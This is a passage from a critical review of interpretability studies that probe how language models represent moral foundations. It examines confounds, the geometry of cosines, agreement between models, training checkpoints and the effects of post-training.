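Moral sentences also tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson's sentiment probe shows that the model tracks positive and negative wording, but it doesn't settle whether the foundation probes rely on emotional charge. Settling that would require pairs of sentences that differ in emotion but have no moral content, such as one about a storm that destroys a garden and one about a storm that waters it. Reblitz-Richardson names this kind of control as the main one still missing.

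Yu and colleagues checked the length and tone of their vignettes. They measured tone with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), mainly by looking up emotional words.

| Vignettes | Number | Average words | Average tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 242 | 14.1 | −0.07 |
| Fairness | 217 | 12.9 | +0.04 |
| Loyalty | 216 | 14.7 | +0.21 |
| Authority | 217 | 13.0 | −0.19 |
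| Purity | 217 | 12.6 | −0.03 |
| Social conventions | 216 | 11.9 | +0.01 |

They conclude that the lengths are comparable and that the foundations are not uniformly more negative than the conventions, so one shared "negative" direction is unlikely to explain the results. The second conclusion is right, but each foundation's direction comes from its own comparison with the conventions, so each could have its own confound. For example, the authority scenes are a full standard deviation more negative than the convention scenes, and the loyalty scenes are about 0.8 standard deviations more positive.

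The gap in length is even larger. Loyalty scenes average 2.8 words longer than convention scenes, a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations, because lengths within a category vary by less than two words. If the lengths are normally distributed, a random loyalty scene is longer than a random convention scene about 88% of the time. Length therefore separates the vignettes far better than any of the directions separates the comments.

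These confounds could even have produced the ranking of the foundations. If moral comments on Reddit are mostly complaints, a direction with some negativity mixed in would separate them from controls better, and one with some cheerfulness mixed in would do so less well. That would fit the results, in which authority came out strongest and loyalty weakest. Yu and colleagues could test this conjecture by removing the tone and length components from each direction and scoring the comments again.

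VADER may also miss the tone that matters most, which is disgust. A scene about eating pizza off a corpse can be revolting without containing many words that its dictionary counts as negative. A purity direction could therefore respond to disgust even though the purity scenes look neutral in the table.

### What the control comments are

Yu and colleagues define the control comments in one place as all comments that lack a given foundation's label, but they call them "social-norm samples" in the formula for the standardized distance and non-moral in a passage on Llama-3.1-8B. The controls are most likely the non-moral comments, because Trager and colleagues' corpus has a non-moral label, which covers 10,220 comments, but no label for social norms.

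The choice of controls changes what a good score means. If the controls included comments about the other foundations, the loyalty direction would need to respond to loyalty in particular to score well. When the controls are non-moral comments, a single detector for moral content would do well on all five tests. Unlike the convention scenes, non-moral comments also need not describe a breach of anything, so this comparison may not cancel out the effect of oddness.

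The moral comments and the non-moral controls also come from different parts of Reddit. Three forums for personal stories and advice (r/AmItheAsshole, r/confession and r/relationship_advice) supply 51% of the care comments and 45% of the purity comments in the full corpus, but only 14% of the non-moral ones. A direction that only detected people describing their private lives would therefore separate care comments from controls. Matching the controls to the moral comments by forum would prevent this.

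Authority comments come from those three forums about as rarely as the controls do (13%), so private life can't explain why authority scored highest. Talk of institutions may be part of the explanation. Among the sparse autoencoder features closest to the authority direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one responds to writing about organisational management and another to job titles that contain the word "assistant". The direction may partly track this topic, which is likely to come up in authority comments whether the writer respects the institution or despises it.

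Yu and colleagues put the size of the corpus at 61,200 posts, but Trager and colleagues collected 16,123 comments. Adding up the annotators assigned to each comment gives about 61,100 annotations, so the larger figure probably counts each annotation as a post. If so, the same comment could appear several times, possibly under different labels, and the test would contain less independent evidence than its size suggests.

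### Trying the directions on other texts

A language model wrote both the training and the test sentences for Reblitz-Richardson's probes, so the probes could have learned patterns in that model's writing. To check, Reblitz-Richardson took 30 of the original human-written vignettes, the five per foundation that readers had most consistently assigned to the intended category. In OLMo-2 7B, the cosine similarity between directions from these vignettes and difference-in-means directions from the generated pairs ranged from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty).

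These cosines are small but well above the 0.02 or so that chance typically produces in this model, so the two sets of texts share something. It isn't clear that they share anything specific to each foundation, because Reblitz-Richardson reports only the matched comparisons. If the care direction from the vignettes were as close to the loyalty direction from the pairs as to the care direction from the pairs, the agreement would reflect moral content in general.

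Reblitz-Richardson also tested the probes on 300 short dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of pain. With the cut-offs learned from the simple sentences, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance. But for every foundation, the moral text scored higher along the probe direction than its paired neutral text more than 95% of the time.

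Both results can be true because longer narratives shift all the scores. Suppose betrayals average 7 and neutral sentences average 2, with a cut-off of 4.5. If the narrative style adds 4 to every score, the averages become 11 and 6, and the old cut-off classes almost every text as moral, even though the moral texts still score higher. A probe that works on one kind of writing may need a new cut-off for another, even if its direction still separates moral from neutral texts.

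Comparing each text with its own twin is also the most lenient way to score a direction. The twins share a setting and a style, so most other sources of variation cancel. Two random Reddit comments differ in subject, length and mood, among other things, which adds noise to their scores. This added noise is probably a large part of why the same kind of method gives 95% in one study and 61% in the other.

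The foundations account for little of the variation even among the generated sentences. Reblitz-Richardson ran two standard clustering algorithms on the moral sentences' activations in OLMo-2 7B, without the labels, and compared the clusters with the foundations. Agreement at the best layer was 0.032, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A probe trained on labels can find the loyalty sentences, but they do not form their own cluster.

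## How the foundations are arranged, and whether models agree

A model's directions for loyalty and authority may each be easy to detect and still be nearly identical. The angles and distances among the foundation directions make up the model's moral geometry. Researchers measure this geometry to find out whether models represent morality as one thing or several, whether the foundations divide into the individualizing and binding groups, and whether models from different developers have similar geometries.

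### One moral direction, six, or something between

Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three arrangements by the average cosine between foundation directions. If the directions collapse, the average is near 1, and the model has a single detector for moral content. If they are isolated, the average is near 0, and the direction for care is no more related to the one for fairness than to one for verb tense. In the third arrangement, which Reblitz-Richardson calls integration, the average falls between these values, and the directions are distinct but share a component, like the ribs of a half-open umbrella, which point different ways but all lean towards the tip.

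At the eighth of OLMo-2 1B's 16 layers, the 15 pairs of foundations have an average cosine of 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Every pair has a positive cosine at every layer, and the average stays between 0.22 and 0.27. The average is similar in OLMoE-1B-7B (0.22 to 0.29) and a little lower in OLMo-2 7B (0.19 to 0.24).

An angle of 75 degrees is not far from a right angle and needs a baseline for comparison. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on matched pairs for non-moral distinctions, such as tense and topic, and the average cosine between them was only 0.013. So training six probes this way doesn't by itself create a shared part.

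A different choice of comparison texts does create one. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with a single pool of 40 neutral statements, the average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. Simple geometry explains most of this. Let $m_i$ be the average activation for concept $i$ and $n$ the average for the neutral pool, and suppose that all these vectors have the same length and lie at right angles to one another. Each concept's direction is $m_i - n$, so the cosine between any two of them is

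$$\frac{(m_i - n)\cdot(m_j - n)}{|m_i - n|\,|m_j - n|} = \frac{|n|^2}{|m|^2 + |n|^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $|m|$ is the common length of the concept averages. The concepts have nothing in common, but subtracting the same vector from all of them gives their directions a cosine of 0.5.

This weakens one of the supporting results. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the geometry from 30 human-written vignettes and found average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62 in OLMo-2 7B, which he counts as a replication of the shared part. But those directions all subtract the same neutral baseline, so they would have high cosines even if the foundations were unrelated. The cosines also depend on how the directions are found. At the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, directions from differences in means have an average cosine of 0.41, while directions from probes on the same sentences average only 0.22. The figure of 0.26 therefore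 depends on the model, the texts and the method, and it is best to compare it only with figures obtained in the same way.

### Two statistics that add little

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions" at every layer of all three models. The calculation subtracts the average of the six directions from each one, then counts how many perpendicular axes are needed to capture 90% of the remaining variation. The subtraction makes the six vectors sum to zero, so each is determined by the other five, and the count cannot exceed five. Six random directions also give five.

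Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and concludes only that the figure rules out collapse. The low cosine is evidence against collapse, but this figure is not, because subtracting the average removes whatever the directions share. Six directions with cosines of 0.95 would still differ slightly, and if those differences were unrelated, they would also span five dimensions.

The other statistic is the share of the directions' variance that lies along their main common axis, this time without subtracting the average. It is 0.38 for the foundations and 0.18 for random directions. Suppose that $k$ directions of length 1 all have the same cosine $c$ with one another, and let $s$ be their sum. Each direction's dot product with $s$ is $1 + (k-1)c$, and the squared length of $s$ is $k(1 + (k-1)c)$. The share of each direction that lies along $s$ is the first quantity squared, divided by the second:

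$$\frac{\left(1+(k-1)c\right)^2}{k\left(1+(k-1)c\right)} = \frac{1+(k-1)c}{k} = \frac{1 + 5 \times 0.26}{6} \approx 0.38$$

The 38% thus follows from the average cosine and adds no independent evidence. The formula also reproduces the results for the two non-moral sets (0.18 and 0.61).

### Is the shared part moral?

Only one of the six non-moral probes concerns sentiment, so they can't show what different kinds of upsetting text have in common. The missing control for emotional tone would need several upsetting topics without moral content, such as illness, floods and broken machinery. If the directions for these topics also had an average cosine near 0.26, what the moral directions share could just be unpleasantness.

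A much larger study gives some reason to think emotional tone explains part of it. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty or order and chaos. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, with matching characters and settings. Each direction is the difference between the two sides' average activations. In all three model families tested, the largest shared axis runs from good to bad and accounts for 23 to 25% of the total. Earning trust lies near one end and exploitation near the other.

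To check that interpretation, Scherbakov and colleagues built another direction from Amazon reviews by subtracting the average activation of one-star reviews from that of five-star reviews. In the middle layers, this direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of all 1,036 concept directions, which nearly coincides with the good-to-bad axis. Since product reviews have little to do with morality, the overlap makes emotional tone a plausible explanation for what the concept directions share in OLMo, but it doesn't measure how much tone explains. Most of the concept pairs also contrast something good with something bad, which builds tone into the directions more strongly than a contrast with neutral sentences would.

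### Looking for the individualizing and binding groups

Moral Foundations Theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and purity in another. If OLMo-2 1B followed this grouping, cosines between foundations would be high within each group and lower across the two groups. The table gives the values at the eighth layer.

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
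|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | | | | |
| Liberty | 0.22 | 0.24 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | | |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | |
| Purity | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The six cosines within the groups average 0.265 and the nine between them average 0.260, so the grouping barely shows here. Liberty should belong with care and fairness but is closer to loyalty and authority.

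Reblitz-Richardson ranked the theory's grouping among the ten possible ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. At this layer, it has the fourth-largest gap between within-group and between-group cosines, so the p-value is 4/10, or 0.40. Even the largest gap would have given 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test therefore could not have confirmed the grouping, however strong it was, and its failure to do so is only weak evidence that the grouping is absent.

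More foundations would make a lower p-value possible. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality, as Atari and colleagues did in their questionnaire, would give seven directions and 35 ways of dividing them into groups of four and three, so the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.03.

The better evidence against the grouping is that a standard clustering algorithm did not produce it at any layer of any of the three models. The algorithm most consistently paired care with purity. The two shared a cluster at 10 of 16 layers in OLMo-2 1B and were also the most stable pairing in OLMoE. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both are about protecting something, whether people from harm or sacred things from degradation.

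That explanation sounds plausible, but the pairing may be due to chance. One of the 15 possible pairs has to be the most frequent, and neighbouring layers have similar activations, so finding the same pair in ten layers is much weaker evidence than ten independent results. In the table, care and purity have a cosine of 0.23, which is below average.

The directions may also be too imprecise to support such fine comparisons. Scherbakov and colleagues calculated directions for the same concept from separate samples of stories and compared them. With eight stories per side, the two versions had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, and with 128 they reached 0.91 to 0.93. Interpolation suggests about 0.75 for 32 examples, the number used for each OLMo direction. Short matched sentences may give more precise directions than the same number of stories, but differences of a few hundredths between cosines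 probably mean little.

### Distances between foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues measured distances instead of angles, using Reddit comments. For each pair of foundations, they took a direction that separates the two and calculated how far apart comments with the two labels lie along it, in pooled standard deviations. They report the largest distance among the layers where the direction has the right sign.

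| Pattern | Models | Exceptions | Expected from the theory's grouping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity is far from the other foundations | 12 of 14 | Qwen3-30B, both versions | No |
| Fairness is nearer to authority than to care | 12 of 14 | Qwen2.5-32B, both versions | No |
| Loyalty and authority are close together | 14 of 14 | None | Yes |

In the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, authority is 0.82 from purity but only 0.07 from loyalty. Across all 14 models, the distance between loyalty and authority ranges from 0.06 to 0.27. The smallest of these distances are no larger than chance would produce with a few hundred comments in each group. Yu and colleagues summarise the typical arrangement as care on its own, purity on its own, and fairness, loyalty and authority together in the middle.

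The OLMo cosines partly match this. Loyalty and authority have the highest cosine in the table (0.33), fairness is slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26), and care and purity have the lowest average cosines with the rest. The match fails for purity and authority, which are far apart in Llama but have one of the higher cosines in OLMo. Most of the other models also don't pair care with purity as OLMo does, although the instruct version of Qwen3-30B places purity close to care (0.19).

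Small distances have two possible causes, which this measurement can't tell apart. The models may hardly distinguish loyalty from authority, or they may distinguish them while the direction computed from vignettes doesn't carry over to Reddit, where a comment about soldiers obeying orders could reasonably receive either label. Training an ordinary classifier directly on the two groups of comments would help to decide. If it separated them easily, that would mean the models do make the distinction and the vignette direction fails to capture it on Reddit.

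Large distances between foundations may partly reflect where the comments come from. The forums for personal stories supply a much larger share of the care and purity comments than of the authority comments. That would push authority away from both, regardless of how the models represent morality, but it would not explain why purity is also far from care.

The count of 14 models also exaggerates the agreement, because it covers seven models in two versions each. Both exceptions in the table involve two versions of the same model. For the fairness foundation, the evidence therefore amounts to six models out of seven. Seven coin tosses would give at least six heads one time in 16, and the models are less independent than coin tosses because they all processed the same vignettes and comments.

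### When two foundations conflict

Reblitz-Richardson also examined the geometry of dilemmas, training a separate probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations to distinguish dilemmas from matched neutral texts. In one dilemma, care conflicts with authority when a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. If a model represented this dilemma by combining care and authority, the dilemma's direction should lie in the plane that contains the directions for those two foundations.

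The measure is the squared length of the dilemma direction's projection onto the plane made from the dilemma's two foundations. For example, if a direction of length 1 extends 0.25 along one axis of the plane and 0.24 along the other, the plane accounts for 0.25² + 0.24², or about 12% of it. In OLMo-2 1B, the average is 11.8% at each dilemma's best layer. Planes made from two foundations that are not in the dilemma account for 4.4%, and random directions for 0.1%.

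The dilemma directions are therefore related specifically to the right foundations. Dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions than those that don't (0.273 compared with 0.196 at the fourteenth layer). OLMoE gives almost the same results as OLMo-2 1B, and in OLMo-2 7B the right plane accounts for 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for the wrong ones.

About 88% of each dilemma direction lies outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this part to features of the conflict, such as tension and the framing of a trade-off, and concludes that the model represents moral tension itself, not "a pre-resolved judgment". The paper also offers a stylistic explanation. The dilemmas are short narratives while the foundation sentences are plain statements, and this difference could account for much of the remainder. Short narratives that involve only one foundation would be a good control,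 because a similar remainder in those could not come from conflict.

The two foundations also contribute about equally to the part inside the plane, with an average balance of 0.486, where 0.5 is even. Only the pair of fairness and purity is clearly lopsided, with purity dominating. Reblitz-Richardson takes the balance as a sign that the model represents both claims without choosing between them. But the probe learned to tell a dilemma from a neutral text, and the dilemma contains both foundations, so a model that always favored the nurse could show the same balance.

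### Several foundations or one kind of harm

Yu and colleagues argue that models separate moral content into several "irreducible geometric dimensions". They take this as support for pluralist theories of moral psychology, such as Moral Foundations Theory, over the view that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm.

Separability does not show that morality has several irreducible foundations. Schein and Gray's theory of harm concerns what makes people condemn an act, and it is compatible with disrespect and desecration being different topics. A model has to distinguish those topics to predict the next word, whichever theory is true. Probes separate verb tenses and sentence topics just as easily, and those distinctions are not moral foundations.

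The geometry doesn't clearly favour the pluralists either. They can cite the 75-degree angles in OLMo, but a harm theorist can propose that the part the foundations share represents harm. Loyalty and authority nearly merge in all 14 models, which fits badly with five irreducible dimensions. This resembles the high correlation between the two that Schein and Gray cite against the foundations.

Yu and colleagues are much more careful in their appendix, where they write that the distances "should not be read as a direct test" of the theory as an account of human moral cognition. They attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance, and say that their results describe how models reorganise moral domains, not how those domains originate in people. The appendix is right, and its more limited claim should replace the stronger one in the abstract and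 conclusion.

A more relevant test would be to find a direction for perceived harm, remove it from the activations, and measure how far the model's ratings of wrongness fall for each kind of breach. If the ratings fell as much for eating pizza off a corpse as for cruelty, the model would be judging both by harm. This would still be a finding about the model, but it would address what the two theories disagree about.

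### Five ethical theories instead of five foundations

In a related study, *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) examined schools of ethics instead of moral foundations. They used the ETHICS benchmark, which covers duty (deontology), consequences (utilitarianism), character (virtue), justice and everyday moral intuition (commonsense). In six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, they trained a probe on each of the five parts and tested it on the other four.

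Xu and colleagues reasoned that if a model had only one general dimension of acceptability, a probe trained on one moral framework should work about equally well on the others. Transfer was very uneven. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on duty scored 67% on character, while one trained on commonsense scored 51% on justice, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that the models represent the frameworks partly separately.

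The benchmark's format could produce the same pattern, because its parts test different kinds of judgement. The character questions are about whether a behaviour displays a named trait, which may be a vice. The consequences questions present two scenarios in random order and require choosing the preferable one, so the probe learns whether the better one comes first. A probe trained on either set should not transfer well to judging whether a single act is just, even if the model has one general representation of good and bad.

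To their credit, Xu and colleagues published follow-up checks that count against their own interpretation. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions on the two versions correlated only weakly. Steering along the probe directions changed whether a model preferred answer A or B but did not make its answers more accurate. Both results suggest that the probes learned the benchmark's layout and wording as well as its ethical content. Xu and colleagues maintain, correctly, that the uneven transfer still stands as a description, but it may describe the benchmark rather than the models.

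They also tested whether disagreement between probes predicts unstable answers. Their conflict score multiplies the gap between the duty and consequences probes by the confidence of the less certain one:

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

Here $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the two probes' predicted probabilities, and $c$ is the confidence of each. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.64, while 0.9 and 0.4 give only 0.10, because the second probe has low confidence at 0.4. In three models, scenarios with higher scores produced more varied answers over ten attempts, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36. Xu and colleagues did not control for the difficulty of the scenarios, which might both raise the scores and make the answers vary.

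The differences between model families are harder to dismiss than the overall pattern, since every model received the same questions. In both the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, the virtue probe and the virtue questions stood apart from the rest. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, only the commonsense probe failed everywhere. Xu and colleagues suggest that Chinese ideas of common sense could be responsible. But Qwen is also Chinese and doesn't show this failure, and the DeepSeek model, unlike the others, was trained for step-by-step reasoning.

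### Comparison with human judgments and brain activity

In *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025) examined several mid-sized models and found that moral foundations were arranged hierarchically, in a way consistent with Moral Foundations Theory. This structure was clearest in the middle layers. Activations in these layers also predicted people's ratings of how wrong various acts were and matched activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the back of the brain's midline.

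The comparison with the brain uses representational similarity analysis. A researcher lists how different the model's activations are for each pair of scenes, does the same for the brain scans, and correlates the two lists. If a model and a brain both respond very differently to a corpse and a queue-jumper, but similarly to two queue-jumpers, the lists will be similar. The method can compare such different systems because it does not need to match individual neurons to individual numbers in an activation.

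It can also show agreement for many reasons. Scenes about corpses differ from scenes about queues in subject, vividness and disgust as well as in moral foundation, and both lists would reflect all of these differences. Qiu (2025) reports that the representations of ordinary concepts that language models learn only by predicting text also capture human judgments and align closely with brain activity. Models therefore align with people on non-moral content too, and Karami and colleagues' result would be more informative with a comparison set of equally vivid non-moral scenes.

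Their conclusion about the theory conflicts with the other two studies, though perhaps less than it seems. A list of differences between scenes can match the theory reasonably well just because two purity scenes are more alike than a purity scene and a fairness scene. That would be evidence that the foundations are separate, but not that purity belongs with loyalty and authority, which the OLMo cosines and the Reddit distances don't support.

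### What agreement between models proves

Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo come from four developers in three countries, but they share some features, especially the closeness of loyalty and authority. These similarities are unlikely to come from a common human morality, because the arrangement of the foundations varied so much between countries in the surveys by Atari and colleagues, and two other explanations fit better.

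The first is overlapping training data. The three OLMo models come from one institute and learned from comparable text, which Reblitz-Richardson lists as a limitation. The other developers don't publish their full training data, but they presumably all used much of the same public web text, a large part of it in English. Models that learned from the same text are likely to produce similar results, so their agreement doesn't count as several independent pieces of evidence.

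The second possible reason for the agreement is that the models all process the same test texts. If the purity vignettes mention bodies and food more often than the others, any model that has learned what those words mean will separate them from the rest, wherever it was trained. A simple word count would separate them too. The agreement would then come from how people and programs wrote the vignettes.

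Scherbakov and colleagues found strong agreement when they compared 1,036 concepts in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. They calculated the cosine between every pair of concepts in each model, then ranked each concept's 1,035 cosines and compared the rankings between models. The median correlation was 0.987, so a typical concept has almost the same neighbours in each model. They conclude that one of the three models can stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts lie near each other.

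Little of this is specific to morality. The list of concepts includes coding errors, punctuality and humour as well as compassion and cruelty. Concepts in a family about working code and reliability have an average cosine similarity of 0.62 to 0.67 with one another, about the same as in a family about warmth and care (0.60 to 0.65). Even the least reproducible concepts, which concern procedures such as working backwards from a goal, reach correlations near 0.9. If models agree this closely about nearly everything, their agreement about loyalty and authority doesn't need an explanation from moral psychology.

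All three models processed the same stories, and the wording differs plainly between the two sides of a concept. A simple classifier that counts words and two-word phrases could tell the sides apart in English with a median score of 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, the word "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one.

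Scherbakov and colleagues checked whether the directions depend on a few giveaway words. For ten concepts, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with fillers such as "thing" and "place" and recalculated the directions in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, so the directions depend on more than those words. The lowest cosine was 0.78, for a concept about the utilitarian choice in a dilemma. But the rest of each story stayed the same, and every model would still process that same text.

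The directions depend partly on which model wrote the stories. Within a single model, directions for the same concept had a median cosine of about 0.87 when computed separately from each of the two story-writing models' text. The direction from one held-out language had a cosine of about 0.95 with the direction from the other four, so changing the writer moved the directions more than changing the language did. One language model wrote most of Yu and colleagues' vignettes and another wrote Reblitz-Richardson's sentences, so some of the structure in each study may come from the model that wrote the text.

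Existing data would allow a stricter comparison. Researchers could calculate one model's cosines from the first writer's stories and another model's cosines from the second writer's stories, then see how far the correlation falls below 0.987. They could also build the same table of cosines from word counts alone. If that table already placed loyalty close to authority and purity farther away, the agreement among Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo would mostly come from the texts.

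## When the structure appears in training and what post-training changes

Models from different developers share parts of their moral geometry, but comparing finished models can't show where it came from. Researchers can measure the foundation directions in checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. They can also compare base and instruct models to see what changes in post-training, the later stage of training.

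### The first 36,000 steps

Ai2 published 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 training steps from 0 to 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson trained the six foundation probes from scratch on each checkpoint and averaged the cosine similarities between their directions over the last ten layers, where resampling the sentences changes the directions least.

| Step | Average cosine | Average accuracy |
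|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

Before training, the directions are nearly at right angles and the probes do no better than chance. Probe accuracy and the cosine between the directions both rise steeply for the first 5,000 steps. Accuracy then stays level, while the cosine slowly falls as the directions spread apart.

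The safer reading is that the geometry and accuracy develop together, although Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the geometry settles first. The measurements give that conclusion only weak support. By step 2,000 the cosine had made 89% of its rise and accuracy 78%, but at step 1,000 accuracy was slightly ahead (48% against 43%). Reblitz-Richardson also says in one place that accuracy stops rising at step 5,000 and in another that it stops at step 25,000.

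The later decline in the cosine is uncertain too. In an earlier run without a fixed random seed (the number that determines a probe's starting weights), the average cosine jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at every fifth checkpoint. Fixing the seed removed the jumps. But if randomness in the probes can move the average by 0.10, a decline of 0.05 is weak evidence of a real change until someone reproduces it with other seeds.

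The individual foundations become detectable at almost the same time. At their best layers, the authority probe reached 100% accuracy by step 1,000, the care and fairness probes by step 2,000, and the other three by step 3,000. This order is not evidence that the model learns about authority first, because authority and care differed by only two test sentences at step 1,000. Picking the best of 16 layers also inflates the accuracies. It gives 62.5% to 75% even on the untrained model, which has learned nothing about morality.

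All of this happens very early in training. The 36,000 steps cover about 76 billion tokens, 3% of the 2.2 trillion that the finished model processed.

### Loaded words and moral meaning in context

These probes could succeed just by detecting words like "betrayed". In June 2026, Reblitz-Richardson probed four sets of sentence pairs at the same checkpoints. A probe counts as successful at the first checkpoint where its accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70%. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that only counts words.

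| What the probe detects | Example of a pair | First success | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Word counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | Step 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" or "terrible food" | Step 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | Giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger | Step 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammar | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | Step 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

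The probe succeeds sooner on sets of pairs where word counting does better, and the order matches the last column exactly. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the timing may therefore reflect only how easy each set is. The order of the last two sets is also uncertain. When Reblitz-Richardson divided the context pairs into training and test sets in four different ways, the probe succeeded at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, so in two cases it succeeded later on context than on grammar.

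A transfer test gives better evidence that the model encodes moral meaning in context. Each of the 200 context pairs varies the motive for an act, its target, its consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of these kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their changed words. In the finished model, the probe scores 85% on average, while word counting drops to 60%. Across the checkpoints, the transfer score starts at 55%, passes 70% at step 3,000 and levels off at about 82% around step 9,000. By this measure, moral meaning in context becomes detectable about 2,000 steps later than loaded words do.

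Word counting is a weak baseline here, though, because it cannot connect "humiliate" with "hurt". A probe for unpleasantness could connect them, and it might transfer between some of these kinds without combining a word with its context. The pairs about targets are the best evidence against this explanation. "Hungry" and "shivering" are less pleasant words than "wealthy" and "bored", but they mark the better acts, because the sentences are about giving away bread and a coat. Transfer was at least 80% for all four kinds, which would be hard to explain by unpleasantness alone. A classifier that uses the typical meaning of each word but ignores the rest of the sentence would be a stronger baseline.

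### Robustness after accuracy levels off

The probe's accuracy on the loaded words reaches about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly changes, so it can't be used to tell whether the encoding keeps changing. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added increasing amounts of random noise to the activations of the test sentences until the probe's accuracy fell below 60%. The critical noise is the amount at which this happens. It is higher when moral and neutral activations lie far apart, or when they differ in many ways at once.

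Averaged over the layers, critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, largely because of the size of the activations rather than a more fragile encoding. Activation size also largely explains why late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones by step 36,000. A typical number in an activation is about 0.13 in the early layers and 1.0 in the late ones, so noise of 0.5 is almost four times the signal in an early layer and half of it in a late one.

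Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same size and ran the test again. Critical noise then stayed almost flat between step 4,000 (13.8) and step 36,000 (15.0), and late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones. The corrected test therefore matches the accuracy curve in showing that the encoding of loaded words changes little after step 4,000.

The noise test was more useful for comparing training texts. Reblitz-Richardson further trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin. The probes scored 74% or 75% in every case. On a version of the noise measure that corrects for size, the repetitive statements gave 1.37, and the other two texts gave 1.75 and 1.87. The difference between the statements and the fables is barely distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.01 to 0.91).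 If it is real, repetition is a more likely cause than moral content, because the fables are full of morals and gave much the same result as Darwin.

### Before and after post-training

Yu and colleagues also compared each base model with its instruct version. Because all 35 combinations of base model and foundation already showed some separation, they conclude that pretraining creates the moral structure and post-training only reorganizes it.

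Post-training changed separation differently across models. Separation for care rose by 0.35 pooled standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B, and separation for purity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. It mostly fell slightly in the larger Qwen models, and it changed by no more than 0.14 for any foundation in Llama-3.1-70B. For scale, a rise of 0.35, from 0.30 to 0.65, would raise the chance that a care comment outranks a control from about 58% to 68%.

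Yu and colleagues measured each change at the layer where the base model separates that foundation best. This favours the base model, because the instruct model's best layer may be different and because the base model's highest score is partly due to chance. The bias makes the increases in Llama and Mistral more convincing and the decreases in Qwen less so. It probably doesn't fully explain the decreases, because the Qwen2.5 instruct models also tend to have lower or similar separation when each model is measured at its own best layer.

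Post-training also made reversed directions much rarer in the Llama models (from 33% of layers to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B). Yu and colleagues interpret this as a commitment to consistent moral polarity.

Another possible explanation is that post-training makes the last token's activation a better summary of any text, moral or not. Yu and colleagues use the activation at that token, where a base model is mostly preparing to predict the next word, while an instruct model has learned to respond to a whole message. They could test this explanation by averaging over all tokens, or by checking whether a non-moral direction, such as one for formality, also becomes more consistent.

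Sparse autoencoder features also seem to change selectively between the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the base version, the features match the fairness and loyalty directions most closely, while in the instruct version they match care and purity best. This shift may not come from post-training, because different groups trained the two versions' autoencoders on different text.

Post-training seems to create at least one moral pattern, which psychologists call the Knobe effect. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person responsible didn't care either way. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave 80 scenarios to base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and asked for ratings of intention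 from 0 to 10. The base models rated harmful effects only 0.06 to 0.51 points more intentional than helpful ones. The gap was 1.60 to 3.83 points in the instruct models and 3.15 in a group of 22 people.

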